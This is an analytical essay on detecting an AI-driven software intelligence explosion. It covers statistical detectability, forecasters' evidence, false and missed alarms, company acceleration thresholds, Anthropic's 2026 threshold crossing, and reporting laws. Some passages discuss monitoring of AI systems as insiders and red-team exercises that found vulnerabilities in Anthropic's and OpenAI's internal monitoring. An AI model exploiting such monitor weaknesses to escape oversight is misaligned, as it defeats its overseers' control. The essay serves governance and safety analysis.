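### How soon could anyone be sure?

Improvements arrive at irregular intervals, so a few quick ones in a row could be luck. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) add this randomness to the growth model and ask how many improvements an observer must see to tell acceleration from steady growth. They make the problem easy by assuming that the observer knows the normal rate of progress and how strong the acceleration would be, and sees every improvement as it happens.

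If each improvement doubles software quality, an observer who accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction needs to see eight or nine of them. That takes about 17 months, and by then the pace is roughly ten times what it was. If each improvement adds only 5%, the formula gives about 45 improvements, but the observer can be confident when the pace has a little more than doubled. Many small measurements therefore give much earlier warning than a few large ones. Benchmark scores for new models arrive only a few times a year, whereas a company could test its training efficiency every week.

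Even an observer who knew r exactly couldn't predict the date well. Starting from a 4.5-month doubling time, with improvements that each double software quality, the model reaches its endpoint after 19 months on average, but has a 5% chance of reaching it within 10 months and a 5% chance of taking more than 32. Li and colleagues calculate that, to have a 95% chance of being ready in time, a response that takes twelve months to prepare has to start while software quality still takes at least 5.6 months to double, which in this example is before the explosion begins.

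Uncertainty about r widens the range further. Li and colleagues use the 90% range for computer vision, 0.73 to 2.09, and find a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years. They stress that none of these numbers are forecasts. Their model also supports Ord's point that a fixed delay in each round of the feedback loop keeps growth from becoming infinite.

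### Evidence that would change a forecaster's mind

*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists observations that would make a software-only intelligence explosion seem more likely. They bear on three questions: whether returns to research labour are high enough to start an explosion, whether research needs a lot of computing, and whether returns would fall before AI became superintelligent.

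| Question | Observation | Weight the author gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial returns | Progress keeps accelerating after the supply of chips nears its limit | Strong |
| Initial returns | A randomised trial, or another study that separates labour from compute, finds compounding gains | Strong |
| Initial returns | Companies with less compute keep up through talent | Medium |
| Initial returns | AI coding tools make researchers much more productive | Weaker |
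| Need for compute | Academics with a few chips, or Chinese companies under export controls, keep making large contributions | Strong |
| Need for compute | Methods found in small experiments work in large models | Strong |
| Need for compute | Conceptual or mathematical work proves especially useful | Weak |
| Later returns | New ideas keep coming at the same rate for a given amount of labour | Relatively weak |
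| Later returns | Neuroscientists find that much more efficient ways of learning exist | Relatively weak |

Evidence that labour feeds back into faster progress would change the author's view most, followed closely by evidence that compute isn't a bottleneck. The most immediate sign would be shorter and shorter doubling times for algorithms at the leading companies. But the compute used for experiments has been growing too, and the author says this has already made it hard to estimate returns.

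This is why a limit on chip supply would be so informative. It is the closest thing to fixed hardware that could happen unplanned. But the limit would have to apply to the company being observed, since a rich company can outbid others for chips when global supply is tight.

The author gives coding less weight because research taste (judgement about which ideas are worth trying) will probably be the main constraint once AI can do all the work. The large productivity gains reported at Anthropic are therefore weaker evidence about r than their size suggests.

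Some of the other tests are getting harder to apply. The author cites Anthropic as a company that made up for less compute with talent, but Anthropic now spends almost as much on compute as OpenAI. Academic contributions are still informative, but the author notes that it may be hard to know whether companies had already made the same discoveries. A rediscovery would show that the idea took little compute to find, but not that academics were adding to progress at the frontier.

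Even with better measurement, evidence about later returns would be weak, because today's rate of progress is a poor guide to how hard it will be to find ideas that no one has looked for yet. A steady interval between major inventions, such as AlexNet, the transformer and GPT-3, is one possible clue, but few people recognised the transformer's importance immediately, and an indicator that takes years to read can't serve as a warning.

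The author expects reasonably decisive evidence by 2030. That may be too late, since AI would be completing months-long research projects by mid-2028 under one of the tentative extrapolations that Chan and colleagues mention.

### An ability that people never scaled

A commenter on the post objects that most of this evidence comes from human research, which may be the wrong evidence to use. On this view, a software-only explosion depends on some mental ability that AI systems can increase but humanity hardly can. Similarly, knowing how many years passed before COVID-19 appeared wouldn't tell anyone how fast it would spread.

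The commenter suggests several candidates. AI might learn to produce good designs from far fewer experiments. It might train itself in skills that are useless on their own but build on one another, as basic science does. Or it might develop theory so quickly that it did a thousand years of human work without running any experiments. The commenter expects that without such an ability, progress would take long enough for a lot of new hardware to arrive, so the explosion wouldn't be software-only.

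The author accepts that returns to human labour may be a poor guide late in an explosion, but early on, AI systems may work much like a large human workforce, particularly if people still manage them. If returns to such labour are too low, an explosion is less likely to start. The author also expects partial automation to provide evidence about AI labour itself.

The commenter replies that when an AI system fails to start an explosion, this shows only that its level of ability isn't enough, and the next system might still succeed. The probability of an explosion should therefore fall slowly with each failure. Suppose an observer gives a 50% chance that no system will ever start an explosion, and spreads the other 50% evenly over the next ten generations. After three generations without an explosion, the chance of one has fallen from 50% to 41%.

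The objection weakens reassuring evidence more than alarming evidence. A low r measured from human research may not apply to a later AI system with abilities people lack, but a high r measured from AI's own research would be much harder to dismiss. The objection also implies that companies should repeat their measurements with every new model and watch for the abilities the commenter describes. A good first measurement would be the number of experiments a model needs to answer a research question.

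But the argument is difficult to test, because someone can always propose another hidden ability that the next model might have. This makes it a better reason to keep looking than to expect an explosion.

### False alarms

Soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Benjamin Todd considered whether the model was the start of a feedback loop in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He concluded that it was too early to tell, though a fluke or an unusually large training run seemed more likely to him.

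**A burst of compute.** Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so Todd thought it might be about five times as large. If Anthropic also used five times the training compute, that would add about 10 points to the model's capability score, based on the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues use. That is about eight months of progress at the old rate, without any better algorithms. No company can increase its training compute that much every few months for long.

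A one-off jump in the rate of progress can be mistaken for continuing acceleration. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 made progress faster, but the new trend was roughly straight. To check for continuing acceleration, Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a straight line and one that keeps getting steeper, and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit. This test helps because a curve that bends upwards can fit past data well just by being more flexible.

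The choice of scale can determine whether a model's results look like a warning sign. On Anthropic's own index, Mythos looked like six months of progress in two months, but outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's public index put it on trend. Todd guessed that the results differed because Anthropic's index contained more coding and agentic tasks. However, a reader pointed out that the outside estimates were converted from the same Anthropic scores, so the difference came from the scale alone.

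A company can also raise its models' scores by training them on tasks that resemble the tests. The best protection is a new test that developers could not have trained for. If a model is far ahead of the trend on old benchmarks but only on trend on new ones, its developer has probably improved the model's test performance more than its research ability.

Todd proposed waiting to see whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend, which was a sensible guard against reading too much into one model. But METR later found that Anthropic had probably been progressing about twice as fast since the previous October, so waiting would have delayed a correct alarm by months.

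### Missed alarms

Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. If outsiders see each model six months after the company starts using it, then in the worked example they would notice after 15.5 months that the pace of progress had doubled. By then, progress would be more than five times as fast as at the start and less than seven weeks from being ten times as fast.

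Saturated tests could also hide an explosion, because scores level off just when progress may be speeding up. Todd noted that the longest task in METR's set took people 30 hours, but he expected Mythos to have a time horizon of around 40 hours.

A threshold can also be too high to give early warning. According to Cotra, Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is met when overall progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as its quickest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the worked example, half the time to the model's endpoint has passed by the time the pace doubles. An alarm set at 1.5 times the old pace would go off about three months earlier. It would also give more false alarms, given that METR estimated one speed-up at about 2 times but could not rule out 1.3.

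Someone also has to decide that a company has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out almost four months after that date. It helps that AI need only be a "plausible" cause, because proof could take much longer.

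### What would persuade forecasters?

METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute that bears on how late convincing evidence might come. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. They then said how various test results would change their estimates.

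| | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| Chance if AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Success at month-long projects more than doubled the superforecasters' estimate, bringing it close to the experts' estimate, which barely changed. The experts would have considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

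Neither group thought they would learn much from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected this by 2027. The results they found informative would come when AI was already close to doing the whole job. Those results would give little warning before full automation, when the 9.5 months in the worked example would begin.

The study's definition of acceleration also requires as much growth in effective compute within two years as there was in the six years from 2018 to 2024, so nobody could confirm acceleration until most of those two years had passed. The numbers are only suggestive, because the study had 18 participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

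### Signs that work better together

Faster gains in algorithmic efficiency are ambiguous when a company is also adding chips. Research compute per unit of AI labour helps resolve the ambiguity. This is the computing the company uses for experiments divided by the amount of research its AI systems do.

| | Efficiency gains speeding up | Efficiency gains steady or slowing |
|---|---|---|
| **Research compute per unit of AI labour falling** | AI labour is probably driving the speed-up | A shortage of chips, or harder ideas, is probably holding research back |
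| **Research compute per unit of AI labour steady or rising** | Extra chips could explain the speed-up | No sign of a software-only explosion |

Suppose a company's AI systems do ten times as much research as they did a year ago with the same experiment compute, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. That would be strong evidence of a software feedback loop. If experiment compute had also grown tenfold, the same efficiency gains would be much weaker evidence.

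Total research compute still matters even when compute per unit of AI labour falls. If AI labour grew tenfold and research compute fourfold, compute per unit of labour would fall by 60%. Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula, the added compute would still account for a third of the growth in research effort, measured in doublings.

A new training method invented by people could also speed up efficiency gains while AI labour happened to be growing. A record of which ideas came from AI would help rule this out, as would a further speed-up after the new method's gains had run out.

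More signs help only if they can't all go wrong for the same reason. An observer who starts with a 10% chance that a feedback loop is under way, then sees three independent signs, each three times as likely with a loop as without one, should raise that estimate to 75%. But a single better coding model could raise code output, staff survey results and coding test scores. The second and third signs would then add almost nothing, and the estimate should stay near the 25% that one sign supports.

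The rental price of chips would be another useful sign because it doesn't depend on what AI companies choose to publish. Todd expects it to rise towards the value of the work AI can do on a chip. The price normally falls by about 30% a year, but by the spring of 2026 it had risen 30% in four months. An H100 cost about $2 an hour and could run roughly ten GPT-5-level workers. If AI could fully replace remote office workers, Todd thinks the price might approach $50 an hour. Demand from customers running coding agents would also raise the price, so a rise would be a stronger sign if companies were also moving chips from customers to their own research.

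Waiting for stronger evidence shortens the warning. Three successive doublings, each faster than the last, would be much better evidence than one fast quarter, but they take 10.6 months in the worked example, leaving only six and a half months before the tenfold pace.

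## Who is watching, and what happens when a sign appears?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for a dramatic AI-driven speed-up of progress. It had not yet worked out what this would mean for its plans. For now, AI companies do most of the monitoring themselves. They write the thresholds, hold nearly all the data and have a large say in what outsiders may publish.

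### Where companies have drawn the line

Anthropic's threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safety measures it plans as its models become more capable. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is met if a model can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles, so that one year brings as much as two would have before.

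For the doubling to count, Anthropic must observe or expect it. The new pace must be twice what the company would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. AI, rather than more staff or chips, must be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to bring even greater acceleration.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable thresholds. The table uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

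| Company | Threshold | What the company plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers, or the pace of progress doubles because of AI | Record and monitor critical development work, step up security research and alignment tests, report on progress |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Tighten security |
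| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Tighten security and review the safety case before large-scale internal use |
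| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Tighten security further, with the same review |

OpenAI's "Critical" level is the only one in the table that calls for a halt, but its criterion for the pace of progress would probably be met too late. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, progress reaches five times its starting pace after about 15 months, and ten times its starting pace less than two months after that. By the time OpenAI had seen several months of progress at five times the old pace, the pace would already be far beyond ten times. The level's other criterion, a superhuman AI researcher, could give earlier warning, but OpenAI would have to recognise such a system.

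Google DeepMind does not define "substantially" with a number. This avoids arguments over whether the pace has risen by 1.9 or 2.1 times, but it leaves Google to decide what counts as substantial.

Companies also publish many figures that don't commit them to any action. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI report measures such as staff productivity and how often people step in to help agents, but neither has proposed values of these measures at which it would limit its research.

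### From "less than two" to "met"

METR (2026) accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report because of other evidence, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied solely on what Anthropic presented. It also recommended that Anthropic report indicators that give earlier notice.

Anthropic then rewrote the threshold. The current policy took effect in July, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold among the company's changes. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new definitions are more specific. That makes the threshold easier to check, but the company could also move it by rewriting it again.

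In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, but it thought AI had been key to sustaining the faster trends. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was below the threshold.

The private version was less reassuring, with a central estimate just below two. According to Brinsa, the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true overall figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", though both are accurate.

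METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the last date the report covered. But most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its prospectus had to describe the risks of the business. The company filed three versions in about two weeks:

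- **26 October.** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November.** It added that this had already happened to it in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It had not designated any current model as exceeding it.
- **10 November.** It announced that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

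*Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that, in the second version, Anthropic also told investors it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. The company was considering a policy change to keep people in control.

On 5 November, between the second and third versions, METR published its finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Based on her reading of METR's assessment and the policy, Cotra wrote a day later that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

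On 9 November, the day before the final change, Anthropic wrote in its technical document on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it was uncertain but did not consider the model to have met the safety threshold. This doesn't contradict the statement in the prospectus, which is about where the company's research is heading rather than a single model. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the public learned about the threshold from an amendment to the share prospectus.

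### A threshold inside the margin of error

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. METR's 95% interval for the rise in Anthropic's benchmark trend was 1.5 to 2.8, a standard error of about 16%. With that error, an evaluator would need a reading of about 2.6 to be 95% sure that the pace had at least doubled, and about 1.5 to be 95% sure that it had not.

Between those readings, a company that answers "not yet" and a critic who answers "already" can both be reasonable. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, progress takes about five months to cross this zone. The true uncertainty is larger, because the interval doesn't account for the choice of statistical model.

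The baseline is also open to argument. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI. Suppose a company's models now improve by 30 points a year on some index. If the old pace was 15 points a year, the pace has doubled, but if someone finds an earlier stretch at 18 points, the ratio drops to 1.7. The longer a stretch must last to count as sustained, the lower the baseline is likely to be, and the easier the threshold is to meet.

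The condition about causes is similarly open to argument. The policy distinguishes AI's contribution from that of more compute. But in Tadepalli's explanation, a company buys extra chips for experiments because AI has made those chips more useful, so their contribution could be counted as either.

A company could reduce these disputes by deciding in advance how much uncertainty it will tolerate. For example, it could promise to act once there is a one-in-four chance that the pace has doubled. If the measurement error were 16%, it would act at a reading of about 1.8. Anthropic's private figures in August would have triggered this rule if they were about as precise as METR's, without any argument over whether 1.97 counted as a doubling. The rule would also produce more false alarms, so the first response would have to be one that does little harm if it proves unnecessary, such as giving auditors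 more access.

Benchmark scores are a lagging indicator, so a company that waits for them will always act late. Anthropic's decision to count expected acceleration addresses this problem, but outsiders can check a forecast even less easily than a measurement. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not publish, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it expects to cause acceleration, how much or when.

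Some researchers doubt that numerical thresholds can work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One argued that making a red line more concrete makes it less relevant to the danger of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. A doubling is easy to state, but it matters mainly as a sign that progress may keep accelerating, which the company can only forecast.

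### What meeting the threshold changed

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Its main planned measure, which it calls "eyes on everything", is to record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are trustworthy. It wants its staff to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined.

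These measures address the danger that people lose track of research done by AI, but they would do little to slow that research. Anthropic's policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but the company says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

Monitoring of this kind has had weaknesses. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in October, with someone from Redwood Research, had the same result.

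Bodkin and colleagues propose a trigger based instead on whether people understand the research. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, as in an oral exam. If nobody could explain an important part, work on that piece would stop until somebody could. Repeated failures would suspend the team's right to release its work.

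This has the advantage that nobody needs to estimate the pace of progress. It would also limit that pace, because research could not for long run faster than people could learn to explain it, and companies might resist it for that reason. It would be a poor warning sign on its own, since a company could pass every audit while its progress doubled.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also covers models that a company uses only internally. The framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from internal use, and the developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks, by default every three months. The state can withhold these summaries from the public.

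New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require companies with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, an amount Anthropic spent on computing about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

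The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, comes closest to requiring the relevant disclosure. A company that signs has to describe how it uses its most capable models, including to develop other models. But the description is due before a model goes on the market, so a company that kept its best system for its own research could delay the report for as long as it delayed the release.

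Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, conclude that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. SB 53, for example, is about catastrophic risk, and faster research is not in itself a catastrophe. In August, Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models was low, and METR agreed, even though both thought the pace of progress might have doubled. A regulator who received only the conclusion about risk would not have learned of this possible acceleration.

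Federal law could also replace some of these rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### What companies could have to report

Chan and colleagues propose that companies report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. They group the information by the question it would help answer:

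| Question | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| Is an explosion likely? | How far compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes such as training runs hold research back; how R&D spending divides between people, experiments and running AI researchers |
| Has one begun? | The share of research contributions that AI produces; improvements in algorithmic efficiency |
| Are people still in control? | How the company decides to use AI more widely in its research; where AI takes part in high-stakes decisions; who oversees it; incidents involving internal systems |

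Spending data may be the most valuable addition, because without it nobody outside the companies can properly estimate r or tell how much of a speed-up came from chips. The second row would be more useful if companies had to report efficiency at a fixed amount of compute, because raw progress is ambiguous.

Under the proposal, governments could also require independent evaluators to test AI systems before a company uses them internally, or place auditors inside the companies. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at nuclear plants, and another federal agency supervises large banks. The strictest rules would apply only to companies whose systems were at the frontier of AI research ability or above a set level of it.

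Commercial secrecy is a much stronger objection to publishing details than to reporting them to a regulator. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, publishing the details could speed up the process the reports were meant to track. But a bank supervisor sees confidential accounts without publishing them, and METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. A regulator could likewise publish the estimated pace and keep the methods secret.

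However, secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the regulator's reasoning. METR said that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Confidential reports could also leak, and the agency that held them would be an attractive target for spies.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least for measurement. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. Even at $1 million per person-year, that labor would cost roughly what Anthropic spent on computing every seven minutes in the third quarter. This excludes the time of Anthropic's own staff and the free tokens it supplied, but neither is likely to change the conclusion. Running the same assessment all year at five companies would take about a dozen people.

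Monitors need to understand frontier research well enough to notice what a company has left out. Such people may be harder to find than to pay, because the companies compete for the same experts. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, partly to track recursive self-improvement, but it depends on companies to grant it access, so a legal right of access would matter more than extra money.

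Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare ways to slow automated research, such as limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, or plans to pause particular research workloads in data centres. They acknowledge that a government could abuse such powers, for example by holding back every company except one it favours.

### A delay of six weeks

After reading Anthropic's October prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. A month later, Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own.

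In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models reliably act as their developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

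The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such a small effect is believable because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving the recipe while they wait, so the run will start later but from a better design. Most R&D compute also goes to work other than final training runs, and other companies can keep developing their own models.

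Six more weeks of work on security could be worthwhile even if dangerous AI capabilities arrive only two or three days later than they otherwise would, though a delay that short would achieve little by itself.

The 14-day wait would also have little effect at first. Suppose a new model makes researchers 20% more productive than the old one. Under Greenblatt's formula, software progress would be about 10% faster with the new model, so each two-week wait would delay progress by about a day and a half.

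The same rule would have a much larger effect during an explosion. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the ninth doubling of software takes about half a month. If each doubling came with a new model, a 14-day wait would nearly double that time, and later doublings would each take at least two weeks. This works only if every leading company observes the wait and small upgrades to an existing model count as new models. If small upgrades didn't count, a company could improve its existing model a little every day and never have to wait.
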